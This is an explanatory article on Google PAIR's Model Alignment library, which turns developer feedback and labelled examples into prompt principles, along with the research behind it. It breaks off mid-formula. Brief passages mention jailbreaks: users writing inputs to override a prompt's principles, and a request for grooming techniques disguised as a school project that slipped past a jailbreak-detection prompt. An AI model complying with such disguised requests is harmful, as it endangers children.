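# Google PAIR's Model Alignment library: turning feedback into prompt principles

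## What the library is and the research it came from

Model Alignment is an open-source Python library that uses a large language model (LLM) to improve the prompts a developer writes for an LLM. The developer runs a prompt, reads the answer and describes in ordinary language what is good or bad about it. The library sends the prompt, the answer and the comment to an LLM, which drafts a new version of the prompt. The library can also turn a table of labelled examples into a prompt for sorting new examples into the same categories.

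Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team wrote the library. PAIR started in 2017. Its co-leads, Dixon and Terry (2023), write in *Responsible AI at Google Research* that it is part of the company's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team. PAIR publishes research on how people and AI systems interact, along with teaching material and software for inspecting models.

The library is for people building products on a model, often one that somebody else trained. In its documentation, Google says developers usually write a prompt by hand, try it on a range of cases, and then change some words or add a sentence, a process it calls "not very principled". Mullins (2024), in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, pitches the library to developers who have business rules and content policies to enforce, and says they can use Gemini (Google's main family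 of models) or any other LLM to rewrite their prompts.

Google uses "alignment" in the library's name to mean managing a system's behaviour so that its outputs fit a product's needs and expectations. The name could mislead readers who know the word from debates about the safety of advanced AI. The library changes the text given to a model and leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Prompt templates, principles and constitutions

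That piece of text is a prompt template, the fixed wording that an application sends to a model with each user input, with slots for the parts that vary. Google's example is a short statement that an expert scientist will summarise the key points of an article, followed by a slot for the article and the word "Summary". A template often serves as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's input.

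The wrapper is sent with every request, so an edit to it carries over to later conversations, unlike a correction typed into a chat. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the library's interactive half, starts from this difference. People already tell chatbots what they dislike about an answer, and the chatbot often adjusts, but they have to repeat the instruction in the next conversation. The researchers wanted to store that feedback in the prompt.

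Feedback is stored as a principle, a plain-language rule that the model is told to follow, such as "Do not create harmful, sexist, or racist content." The list of principles attached to one prompt is its constitution. According to the package's description page, PAIR's *Model Alignment*, a prompt in the library has three parts: the developer's own opening text (the "model description"), then the principles, then the user's input.

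Both terms come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which used them for a rather different procedure. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful answers. People supervised harmlessness only through about ten written principles and a handful of worked examples. The training had two stages.

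The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful answers. They then had the same model criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer to fix the fault. They repeated this several times, choosing a principle at random each time. In one example, the model replaced a tip for getting into a neighbour's wifi with a warning that doing so invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites, adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces.

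In the next stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human judgments about helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant's weights to favor answers with higher scores.

A model trained with Constitutional AI doesn't need the constitution in its prompt, because training has already changed its weights. PAIR's method needs the principles in the prompt every time, so if a developer deletes one, it no longer influences later conversations. "Critique" in Constitutional AI means the model criticising itself, while in ConstitutionMaker it means a person criticising the model, though with a good deal of help from the model.

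Editing a prompt costs much less than tuning a model. It needs no training run or access to the weights, so it works on commercial models that developers can reach only over the internet. Developers can also read the edited prompt and undo the changes. But Google acknowledges in its own guidance that prompt templates typically give less robust control than tuning, and that hostile inputs are more likely to produce unintended results. Petridis and colleagues add that a model may "forget" older principles as the list grows. They suggest that the principles could later be used to generate fine-tuning data, which would be similar to Anthropic's original procedure.

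Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution, but in January 2026 it replaced its short list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic thinks explaining the reasons will help a model handle new situations better. PAIR still uses "constitution" in the 2022 sense, to mean a list of short rules.

### How people write principles

Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. That was good enough for a research team, but a tool for other people has to address how someone turns a vague dislike of an answer into a usable rule. Petridis and colleagues found that little was known about this.

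The researchers watched eight professionals from a large technology company in a one-hour workshop. Six were software engineers and two were designers, and all had some experience of prompting. The participants spent 25 minutes writing principles for chatbots they chose themselves, using an early version of the tool that didn't help with the writing.

Participants ran into several difficulties. The chatbots were already passable with only a short description, and participants found it hard to imagine a better answer when the current one had no obvious fault. When they did have a complaint, they had to put it into words and then turn it into an instruction, which was often harder. Someone who disliked that the bot hadn't introduced itself, for example, still had to work out what to tell it. Rules that stated what should happen and when (introduce yourself at the start, and explain what you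 can help with) generally worked better than vague ones. Participants also wanted to check whether a rule was having any effect, but the early version only let them restart the whole conversation.

The workshop and some follow-up sessions produced 79 principles for bots that included a chemistry tutor, a travel agent and a role-playing game master. The researchers sorted the principles by when each one applies.

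An unconditional principle applies at every turn. It can set a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), restrict the topic (talk only about planning a vacation), or constrain the form of the answers (a limit of 20 words).

A conditional principle applies only under a certain condition, and conditions differ in how much the model has to keep track of. "Generate an itinerary after all the information has been collected" depends on the whole conversation so far. A rule that a food bot should suggest a different cuisine from the one the user ate last night depends only on the user's latest message. "When providing a list of suggestions, use free text rather than bullet points" depends on what the bot is about to do. The bot can follow some conditional principles in one turn, such as asking for the user's location before recommending a restaurant. Others take several turns. For example, the role-playing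 game's author wanted the bot to put small obstacles in the player's way and not allow success on the first attempt.

Petridis and colleagues compare a conditional principle to a small piece of computation, with a test and an action. The comparison is apt, but the test is weaker than one in an ordinary program, which gives a definite result. A language model has to judge from the conversation whether "all the information" has been provided, and nothing outside the model checks that judgment.

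### From a reaction to a rule

The team next built ConstitutionMaker, a web tool designed around those complaints. The user names a chatbot, describes roughly what it is for, and starts talking to it. At every turn, the tool shows three candidate answers for the user to compare. The user can give any of them kudos by explaining why it is good, critique it by explaining why it is bad, or rewrite it as it should have been. Each kind of feedback produces a principle, which the user can edit. A rewind button takes the conversation back to an earlier point and generates new answers there, so the user can see whether the new principle makes a difference.

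The tool repeatedly combines the bot's description, the current principles and the conversation so far into one prompt. If the prompt is too long for the model, the tool drops the oldest turns of the conversation but keeps the principles.

The tool processes kudos and critique with two further prompts, both few-shot, meaning they contain a few worked examples for the model to imitate. The first takes the chosen answer and generates three possible reasons why it is good, or three why it is bad. The user picks a reason or writes a different one. The second prompt uses the conversation to turn that reason into a specific principle. In the paper's example, the critique of a music bot is only that it did not ask about the user's preferences. The resulting principle tells the bot to ask which genres or artists the user currently listens to before recommending any music. It therefore specifies when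 the rule applies, which people in the workshop tended to leave out. After a critique, the tool also immediately generates new candidate answers under the new principle.

A rewrite is harder to convert into a principle because the user gives no reason for the change. The tool therefore has the model first write a "thought", a short piece of reasoning about how the original and rewritten answers differ, and then derive a principle from it. Earlier versions skipped the thought, and Petridis and colleagues report that the resulting principles captured the difference less well, though they give no figures.

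### The user study

To test whether ConstitutionMaker helped, the team recruited 14 people, again professionals at a large technology company. They were designers, software engineers, data scientists and user researchers, with an average age of 32, and all had written at least a few prompts before. In this within-subjects study, each person used both the full tool and a baseline version, with the order balanced across participants. The baseline kept the rewind function but showed only one answer at a time and left people to write their principles unaided.

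Participants spent 20 minutes with each version, writing principles for VacationBot (a holiday planner) in one and FoodBot (a meal planner) in the other. The researchers encouraged them to aim for at least ten principles per bot, but to write only ones that would be useful to future users. Afterwards, each participant rated both versions on a seven-point scale and took part in an interview.

| Questionnaire item | ConstitutionMaker (mean) | Ablated version (mean) | p-value |
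|---|---|---|---|
| My rules can effectively guide the bot | 5.79 | 4.00 | .007 |
| It was easy to turn feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 | .006 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 | .004 |
| I had to work very hard mentally (lower is better) | 3.00 | 5.21 | .002 |

On a fifth item, whether the tool helped people think of more diverse rules, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .06). Participants felt they had been fairly creative with the plain version too. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs several tests. With five tests, the usual threshold of .05 drops to .01, and the four results in the table are below that. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker overall.

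They also wrote more principles with it, averaging 6.78 per chatbot compared with 4.42 with the baseline (p < .001), though both averages were below the suggested ten.

The extra principles seem to come from a change in how people gave feedback. With the baseline, they mostly waited for the bot to go wrong and then wrote a rule to stop it. One participant explained, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule". When the same people saw three answers, they tended to look for the one they liked best and praise it, and they turned to critique when they disliked all three. Praise can be useful because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. A good answer may be luck, and a rule that describes what was good about it makes a similar answer more likely, but someone who sees only one answer has little reason to think of that.

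Participants produced 95 principles with the full tool: 40 through kudos, 28 through critique, 13 through rewriting and 14 by hand. Rewriting was unpopular because people found it cumbersome. Of the 40 kudos principles, 37 began with a reason the model had suggested and only three with one the participant wrote. Of the 28 critique principles, eight began with a suggested reason and 20 with the participant's own. People were apparently happy to let the model explain why they liked something, but preferred to write their own criticisms.

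Together, the two account for 45 of the 95 principles, so nearly half came from a reason that the model wrote and a participant picked from a menu. Petridis and colleagues think this helps people put an intuition into words, and their interviews partly support this. One man asked FoodBot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one without discussing the others. He disliked the answer but didn't know why until he saw a suggested complaint that it left out the other pizzerias, which he chose. But he also said the suggestions gave him "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike. A person in that position may be recognising the real reason or settling for a plausible one, and the number of principles doesn't show which.

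The conversion step changed feedback more noticeably when people wrote it in their own words. One participant told VacationBot about a week in Japan, immediately got a seven-day itinerary, and objected that it ignored the user's interests. The tool turned her objection into a rule that once the user mentions a location, the bot should ask about their interests before offering any itinerary. She said the rule expressed her point better than she could. Another participant thought a generated principle could be a useful starting point even if it was only half right.

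The evidence has a large gap, though, because every rating records what participants felt. They thought the bots followed the principles from ConstitutionMaker better, but nobody independently scored the conversations to check, and nobody tried the finished prompts on other users. A longer constitution also isn't necessarily better, and some of the principles in the study were too vague, too narrow or in conflict with each other.

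The study also can't show how much the three candidate answers and the kudos, critique and rewrite buttons each contributed, because the ablated version lacked both. A good part of the benefit may have come from seeing three answers side by side, which doesn't require converting feedback into principles.

The participants were 14 employees of a large technology company who already knew how to prompt. They worked for 20 minutes on subjects in which, the researchers acknowledge, they may have had no special knowledge or strong opinions. A lawyer or a nurse writing rules for a bot in their own field might find the tool more useful, or might find its ready-made reasons less convincing. A few participants doubted that written rules were right for everything, and one would have preferred a slider for setting the length of answers.

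### From paper to package

Petridis and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in October 2023. They presented it at the 29th International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI 2024), in Greenville, South Carolina, from 18 to 21 March 2024. It is on pages 853 to 868 of the proceedings, according to the bibliography database dblp (*29th IUI 2024*, 2024). References to the paper sometimes place it at CHI 2024, a different conference on human-computer interaction.

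The code followed within two months. Version 0.1 reached PyPI, the public index of Python packages, on 13 May 2024, according to the release list in piwheels' *model-alignment* (2024). That version already contained the component that learns from labelled examples, which comes from a second PAIR paper, *ConstitutionalExperts*. Nine days later, in *Scaling Responsible AI for Generative Models*, Google DeepMind engineer Meier-Hellstern (2024) still used the research name, presenting "Constitution Maker" to an engineering audience as a way to update prompts for chatbots and classifiers.

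That first version of PAIR's *Model Alignment* had only the principle workflow, which turns feedback into a list of principles and then rewrites the prompt to follow them. Version 0.2, released on 7 October 2024, added a direct workflow that goes from feedback to a new prompt without the list, and support for Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights. On 23 October, Mullins announced the library as part of Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, along with a tool for watermarking AI-written text and an easier way to run PAIR's prompt debugger on Google's cloud.

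## Revising a prompt from feedback on its answers

The interactive half of the library centres on one Python class, `AlignableSingleRun`. Each instance holds a prompt, its principles, the inputs the developer has tried and the model's answers. "Single run" means one request and one answer. ConstitutionMaker handled whole conversations and had a rewind button, whereas a developer using the library sends the input again.

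### The steps in order

The developer first chooses a "model helper", the library's wrapper around an LLM. PAIR supplies one for Gemini models, which it reaches over the internet, and one for Gemma models running on the developer's own machine. The developer can use one helper for everything, or use one to answer the inputs and a second to turn feedback into principles and rewrite the prompt. Using two suits a product that has to run on a small model, because a stronger model can revise the prompt. In a Google demonstration notebook, Gemini improves prompts for Gemma 2.

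Next, the developer sets the opening text with `set_model_description`. Any part that varies goes in curly brackets, as in "Give three uses for the following item: {item}". The `send_input` method fills the slot, sends the prompt to the model and returns the answer.

The developer gives feedback on the answer with `critique_response`, `kudos_response` or `rewrite_response`, which match the three kinds of feedback in ConstitutionMaker. Each method returns the updated list of principles, so the developer can read it before changing the prompt. Then `update_model_description_from_principles` rewrites the prompt to follow the list and returns the new text. The developer can send the same input again to see whether the answer has improved.

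In response to feedback, the library may add a principle, change a related one, or delete one that the feedback contradicts. Suppose the list already contains "Keep each use to one line." The library might raise the limit to two lines after a complaint that the uses need a little explanation, or delete the principle after a request for a full paragraph on each. This saves the developer some tidying of the list, but a careless critique can remove a rule the developer still wants. Comparing the returned list with the previous one would catch that.

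Developers who can't say what is wrong with an answer can ask for suggestions. `generate_critiques` proposes complaints about the answer, `generate_kudos` proposes reasons to praise it, and the developer passes a chosen suggestion to the matching feedback method. In PAIR's example, the model has listed cutting paper, cutting cloth and cutting hair as three uses for scissors. The suggested critiques are that the first item is too general, that the items lack supporting details, and that the first two are too similar. These are reasonable, but none matches the complaint in PAIR's main example, that the list has no creative uses. The prompt never mentioned creativity, so it gave little indication that the developer wanted it.

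Anyone copying PAIR's sample code should change two things. The code creates a `PalmModelHelper`, named after PaLM, Google's model family before Gemini, but the accompanying text mentions helpers only for Gemini and Gemma. `GeminiModelHelper`, used in another example on the same page, is a safer choice. The code also passes the input as a dictionary the first time (`{"item": "scissors"}`) and as a bare string afterward (`"scissors"`). The text describes only the dictionary, so that is the form to use. Both problems appear on the library's pages for versions 0.1 and 0.2.

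### The scissors example in both workflows

PAIR applies the same critique, "the list doesn't include any creative uses", in both workflows.

| | Principle workflow | Direct workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before | Give three uses for the following item: {item} | Give three uses for the following item: {item} |
| New principle | Include at least one creative use for the item | None |
| Prompt after | Give three uses for the following item: {item}. Include at least one creative use for the item. (illustration) | Give three uses for the following item, including at least one creative use: {item} |
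| Model calls for the revision | 2 | 1 |

PAIR doesn't print the rewritten prompt for the principle workflow. The illustration puts the principle after the opening text, where the library adds principles, but the revising model could reword it or work it into the first sentence.

After the principle workflow, the model's new list still includes cutting paper and cutting cloth, but replaces cutting hair with making paper snowflakes. This one creative use is enough to follow the rule. The developer had complained that there were no creative uses, and the library's rule requires only one. If the developer wanted three, they would have to say so in another critique or edit the principle.

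The direct workflow instead uses `update_model_description_from_feedback`, which sends the comment to the model and stores the prompt it returns. Here, too, the model turned the complaint into a request for at least one creative use. PAIR says the new prompt "may be something like" the one in the table, since a model's wording can vary between runs.

The documentation for the principle workflow says that the library automatically adds principles after the opening text, but also that the developer has to call a method to update the prompt from them. It doesn't explain whether a new principle affects answers before that call, or whether the principle appears twice afterward, in both the rewritten text and the list. Developers can inspect the stored text and principles through the object's `data` property.

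### What the list of principles costs

PAIR counts two model calls for each piece of feedback in the principle workflow, one to turn the feedback into a principle and one to rewrite the prompt. The direct workflow needs one, so the principle workflow takes twice as many calls if the developer applies each principle immediately.

But the developer can collect several principles before rewriting the prompt. Ten pieces of feedback then take 11 calls, ten to produce the principles and one to apply them all. These counts exclude the calls that generate answers or suggest feedback. Batching removes nearly all of the extra calls, but all ten comments are then about answers from the old prompt. Several may describe the same fault, and the developer writes the tenth without seeing how the first principle changes the answers. Ten extra calls add little to the total for a prompt that will run thousands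 of times, so it usually makes sense to apply principles one at a time when each is likely to change the answers a lot.

The developer gets a list of principles that people can read and edit. PAIR says the list helps people understand what a prompt is for and share principles between prompts. A company with five chatbots could write its rule about refunds once and use it in all of them. Developers can also add principles they wrote by hand. Google suggests that the list can inform a developer's approach to transparency, since it records the instructions behind a prompt, but the list isn't evidence that the model follows those instructions.

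The direct workflow produces only a new prompt. After ten rewrites, it may be hard to tell which phrase came from which comment, and the model could have dropped an earlier correction. Saving every version with the comment behind it would solve much of this problem. The direct workflow is probably enough for a short prompt that one person maintains, while the list of principles is more useful when colleagues have to review them. Google says developers can switch between the workflows at any time, but a direct edit creates no principle, so anyone who switches should check that the list still matches the prompt.

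### How principles go wrong

Petridis and colleagues describe a man in their study who asked VacationBot to help him narrow down holiday options. The bot began asking him questions, although no principle called for this. He liked the questions and picked a suggested kudos that praised the bot for asking about his budget. The tool turned the kudos into the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and the bot then asked only about budget before making a recommendation.

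A developer can spot an over-specified principle by comparing answers before and after the change to see if anything good has disappeared. They can fix it by editing the principle to cover the whole behaviour, in this case asking about budget, dates, interests and anything else that affects the choice.

Vague principles are harder to notice because they often don't change the model's answers. One participant, using the plain version of the tool, told FoodBot to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences." The participant wanted the bot to ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan. If answers look the same with and without a principle, the developer should rewrite it to state what the model must do and when. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an LLM could help by asking the writer questions, such as what kind of follow-up questions the bot should ask, and using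 the replies to update the principle. The LLM could also show snippets of conversation that follow or break the principle.

Another man asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, and wrote a principle requiring at least ten recommendations. Later in the conversation he wanted a single decisive recommendation, but the bot listed the good points of every option. He added a principle requiring only one recommendation, and the bot then alternated between the two rules.

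Both rules made sense when he wrote them. The library might respond to the second complaint by deleting the first principle as contradictory, which would stop the alternation but lose something he wanted. A better fix would add conditions, so that the bot gives at least ten suggestions when the user asks for options and one when the user asks it to choose.

Petridis and colleagues propose that an LLM could compare principles in pairs to find conflicts. Ten principles make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, although a developer who checks each new principle when adding it only needs to compare it with the existing ones. Pairwise checks would still miss conflicts that involve three or more principles. For example, three principles could require an answer to list five uses, describe each in two full sentences, and stay within 40 words. An answer can follow any two of these, but following all three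 would mean writing ten full sentences in 40 words.

The researchers trace some of these problems to how participants worked. They kept switching between playing the user and designing the bot, and they gave feedback on one turn at a time. One participant thought it might be better to finish a conversation before writing any rules. Participants also tended to test common requests or ones that interested them. The researchers suggest having an LLM invent users, such as a parent looking for a family trip nearby, and simulate their conversations with the bot. A developer using the library can get some of the same benefit by running the prompt on varied inputs before commenting on any answers.

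### How many principles a model can follow

Even clear and compatible principles may fail if there are too many. Petridis and colleagues warned that models stop following older principles, but didn't test this. Other researchers have since measured how well models follow many instructions at once.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. The rules included words to use or avoid, a word count and an exact number of paragraphs, and a program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays from three of the models that followed all the rules.

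| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

This test is strict because one broken rule makes the whole essay fail. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten rules in about 90% of essays and all forty in about 67%. Sonnet 5 did much worse than that with forty. If its failures were independent, its results imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% with forty. More rules therefore gave it more chances to fail and also made it less reliable on each one.

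The limit can be much lower when the rules are difficult. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 rules, such as never using a particular letter. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Each additional rule reduced compliance with structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with rules about words. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two rules.

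Simple rules are much easier to combine. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, replace certain words with others in a meaningless text. It could handle about 37 replacement rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. The maximum length of a constitution therefore depends on the kind of rules in it. A model can satisfy "Include at least one creative use" at any one point in the answer, but it has to keep count throughout to write exactly 50 words, so a developer can probably include more rules of the first kind. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the limits have probably risen.

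The evidence that models forget *older* principles in particular is mixed. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found that their position made almost no difference. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found no consistent pattern in lists of up to ten. Kutomanov describes a test with much longer lists, IFScale (2025), which asked models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. Models missed later instructions noticeably more often when there were 150 to 200. But *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models were better at following later constraints, which would fit the warning if new principles go at the end of the list. The warning about long lists is sound, but which rules a model drops depends on the model and the number of rules.

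Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, which matters when a developer uses the finished template as a chatbot's system prompt. In one test in Kutomanov's survey, compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns of 50-turn dialogues. In another, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points in dialogues of up to 20 turns. A developer could repeat the most important principles in the same way, but this would probably take some extra code because the library normally puts the user's input last.

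It is less clear how much the library's rewriting step can help. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested a similar method, which reorganises a set of instructions once into a structured prompt and reuses it for every query. This helped weak models more than strong ones, but the weakest model still failed to follow about two-thirds of the instructions in the largest set. The paper attributes these failures to interference between instructions, whereas Vasileva found that models mostly failed each rule independently. If rules interfere, removing one troublesome principle could make the model follow several others, but if failures are independent, the developer needs fewer or easier rules.

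Changing the layout doesn't reliably help either. Eliav found no format that worked best for every model, though Gemini 3.5 Flash had particular trouble with prose. With 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 percentage points lower in prose than in plain text, so a rewrite that turns a long list into paragraphs could make the prompt less effective. For very long prompts, *AGENTIF* (2025), a test based on instructions for AI agents, recommends dividing the job into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. The models it tested almost never followed every instruction in prompts of more than 6,000 words.

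### Testing the result, and when to tune instead

A developer who revises a prompt until its answer about scissors looks good still knows little about how it will answer for other items. For example, asking for creative uses may be harmless for scissors but dangerous for bleach. Google advises developers to evaluate a template on examples they didn't use while writing it.

To test a revised prompt, the developer should set some inputs aside at the start and run both the old and new prompts on them, preferably several times because answers vary. The developer should check whether the new principle worked and whether the answers got worse in other ways. If a failure on one of these inputs leads to another edit, the next test needs a new input in its place, because the prompt has now been revised to handle the old one. PAIR documents no scoring method for `AlignableSingleRun`, so developers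 have to set up these tests themselves. Google also recommends prompt debugging tools, which can show which text in the prompt most influenced part of an answer. These tools could help find a principle that has no effect.

Some rules need more protection than a prompt can give, particularly against the hostile inputs that Google warns about. The model receives the principles and the user's message as parts of the same text, and a user can write a message designed to override the principles.

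Tuning is usually more robust than prompt principles but takes more preparation. For safety, Google describes collecting queries likely to make the model break a policy, both innocent questions and deliberate attacks, and pairing them with safe answers. The quality of these examples often matters more than their number. Too much tuning can damage a model's other abilities, and behaviour that is safe in one product may be unsafe in another. If more tuning doesn't help, Google suggests adding separate safeguards that enforce the policy. Principles are a reasonable way to control tone, format and preferences, where an occasional miss does little harm. A rule that has to hold when someone is trying to break it needs tuning, a check outside the model, or possibly both.

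## Learning a classification prompt from labelled examples

Some developers already have examples labelled with the right answers and want a prompt that reproduces those labels. The owner of a comment section, for example, might have a few hundred comments that moderators have marked as hateful or acceptable. The library's `Labeler` class starts from a one-sentence question about the comments, finds ones the model gets wrong, and builds up a list of principles to correct the mistakes. Unlike the interactive half of the library, it doesn't require anyone to give feedback on individual answers.

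*ConstitutionalExperts* (Petridis, Wedin et al., 2024) introduced the method at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The method changes one principle at a time, whereas earlier methods generally rewrote the whole prompt at each step.

### One round of training

The prompt lists principles under each possible label. For hate speech, the principles under "True" describe hateful comments and those under "False" describe the rest. Two models do the work. The scoring model reads the prompt and labels comments, and the optimizer model tries to improve the prompt. A round goes like this:

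1. The scoring model labels a batch of training examples, and the program samples up to three that it got wrong.
2. The optimizer model explains why each of those labels was wrong.
3. For each error, the optimizer model proposes two alternative edits. An edit can add a principle, delete one or reword one.
4. The scoring model tries each edited prompt on a separate set of labelled examples, the validation data.
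5. The program keeps the three prompts that did best and starts the next round from them.

The researchers began with three prompts and ran five rounds. The program selects prompts only by their validation scores, so an edit can be kept even if it doesn't fix the error that led to it. A bad explanation from the optimizer model therefore wastes some computation but is unlikely to make the final prompt worse.

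The closest earlier method is ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023). It shows a model four errors at a time, asks what is wrong with the prompt, and has the model rewrite the prompt to fix the problem. The name refers to gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error. PAIR uses the same comparison in the library's documentation.

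Rewriting a prompt freely can lose its original task. Pryzant and colleagues used one prompt to have a model detect jailbreaks (attempts to get past an AI system's protections). The model missed a message asking for common child grooming techniques for a school project. ProTeGi then produced a candidate prompt for detecting only whether a message was about child grooming. Validation would probably eliminate that candidate, but adding a principle about such requests to the original prompt would have preserved the task.

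Each edit to a single principle responds to one error, and the optimizer model has no explicit record of earlier errors or explanations. Petridis and colleagues warn that an edit may be too specific or may erase a useful part of an older principle. They suggest grouping similar errors before writing a rule. Cui, Xue and colleagues later used batches of 20 examples in *From Errors to Rules* (2026). They included correct predictions because rules written from errors alone worsened results on cases the prompt already handled.

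### The hate-speech prompt in five versions

Petridis and colleagues show the successive versions of a prompt for ETHOS, a dataset of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech. They measure quality with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged comments that were hateful) with recall (the share of hateful comments that the prompt flagged).

| Version | Change | F1 |
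|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with "The comment is hateful" under True and "The comment is not hateful" under False | 0.79 |
| 2 | Adds threats of violence towards an entire group, under True | 0.79 |
| 3 | Adds hate speech directed at an individual, under True | 0.81 |
| 4 | Extends the False principle to rule out hate speech and threats of violence | 0.81 |
| 5 | Tidies the False principle, and limits the first True principle to hatred of a whole group based on characteristics such as race, religion or sex | 0.85 |

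The researchers describe each edit as a small improvement, but two of the four left the score unchanged to two decimal places. Most of the gain came in the last step, which changed two principles, so it isn't clear which one helped. The mention of protected characteristics is the more likely cause, because it gives the model some information about how the annotators decided what counted as hate speech. "Hate speech directed at an individual" is much less informative, since it uses the term the prompt is supposed to explain.

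### Several prompts instead of one

The "experts" in the paper's title are separate prompts for different kinds of input. An embedding model first turns each training example into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts the examples into two or three groups. The training procedure runs on each group to produce its prompt.

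The program embeds each new example, finds the cluster whose centre is most similar, and uses only that cluster's prompt. This arrangement is a mixture of experts. Each prediction therefore needs one extra embedding but no extra call to the scoring model.

Using separate experts makes sense if different inputs need different rules. On a dataset of offensive conversations, one expert learned a rule about sexual innuendo and another learned one about sarcastic replies. But a sarcastic innuendo would go to only one of them, even though both rules apply. Petridis and colleagues suggest combining the experts' predictions, or retrieving the most relevant principles from several experts.

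### Using the Labeler class

PAIR's documentation describes `Labeler` as training one prompt. It shows no clustering step, and the sample code and listed default settings don't include a number of clusters, an embedding model or a way to route examples. A developer who wants a mixture of experts will therefore probably need their own code to cluster the data, train a labeler on each cluster and send new examples to the right one.

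To create a labeler, the developer names the input columns and the label column, lists the allowed labels, and describes the task in a sentence such as "Does the example contain offensive text?" They also supply two model helpers, `train_model_helper` for the optimizer model and `eval_model_helper` for the scoring model. PAIR recommends a larger model for training.

`initialize_checkpoint` creates the starting prompt, and each call to `train_step` runs a round of training. `infer_checkpoint` labels a table of examples with the current prompt, `get_scorecard` compares those labels with the correct ones, and `print_checkpoint` displays the principles.

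| Setting | Paper | Labeler default |
|---|---|---|
| Errors sampled per prompt | 3 | 3 |
| Edits tried per error | 2 | 2 |
| Prompts kept | 3 | 3 |
| Rounds | 5 | Set by the developer's loop |
| Validation data | Official split, or 20% of the dataset | 100 examples |
| Measure | F1 in the reported results | Accuracy |

The difference in the last row matters when one label is rare. If 10 of 100 comments are hateful, a prompt that always produces "False" has 90% accuracy but finds no hateful comments, so its F1 score is zero. A developer with such data should change the `score_fn` setting or train on a more balanced table.

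One line of PAIR's sample code has `model_name=='gemini-pro'`, where Python needs a single equals sign. The sample loop also prints accuracy on the test table after every round, so anyone who uses those figures to decide when to stop needs fresh examples for the final score.

The sample output shows why reading the principles is useful in addition to checking the accuracy. The trained prompt describes "True" comments as expressing hate or discrimination towards a marginalized group, and "False" comments as containing no negative or hateful language towards a person or group. PAIR then applies the prompt to "I hate all people", which fits neither description. The model still has to choose a label, and a developer who noticed the gap could decide which label should apply and add a principle.

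Principles can also overlap. In the paper's best prompt for detecting false political statements, one principle under "No" covers statements that are "true but misleading", and another covers statements that are true but misleading in their original context. The first already includes the second. A principle under "Yes" covers statements that are misleading in a different context, which a model could easily confuse with the other two. Duplicates make the prompt harder to read, but Petridis and colleagues don't know whether duplication also reduces accuracy. They suggest having the optimizer model clean up the list during training.

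Label order also affects the answers, because the models tended to favor the first option. Putting the positive label first should make a classifier flag more examples, which raises recall but may cause more false alarms. Developers can check this by running the finished prompt with the labels in each order.

Petridis and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with two labels. They expect it to extend to other classification tasks, and `Labeler` takes its labels as a list, but their results don't show how well it would sort, for example, support requests into 20 categories.

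### What a round costs

At the paper's settings, each of three prompts supplies three errors and each error leads to two edits:

3 prompts × 3 errors × 2 edits = 18 candidates

Scoring 18 candidates on 100 validation examples takes at most 1,800 calls to the scoring model in each round, or 9,000 over five rounds. The 100 examples are the library's default, not a figure from the paper. These totals assume that every prompt has three errors to sample, that each call labels one example, and that the program doesn't rescore the three existing prompts, which would add 300 calls a round. They exclude the calls that find errors in the training data and the calls to the optimizer model, which needs at least 18 a round if it explains each error in one call and proposes both edits in another.

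PAIR says that higher settings generally improve accuracy but take longer. Their effects multiply, so doubling the numbers of prompts, errors and edits would produce 144 candidates and up to 14,400 scoring calls a round.

The paper's procedure avoids scoring every candidate on every example. It uses a selection method from ProTeGi, an upper confidence bound (UCB) bandit, which spends more of the budget on promising candidates. At each step *t*, the program tests the prompt with the highest value of

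Q + c√(log t / N)

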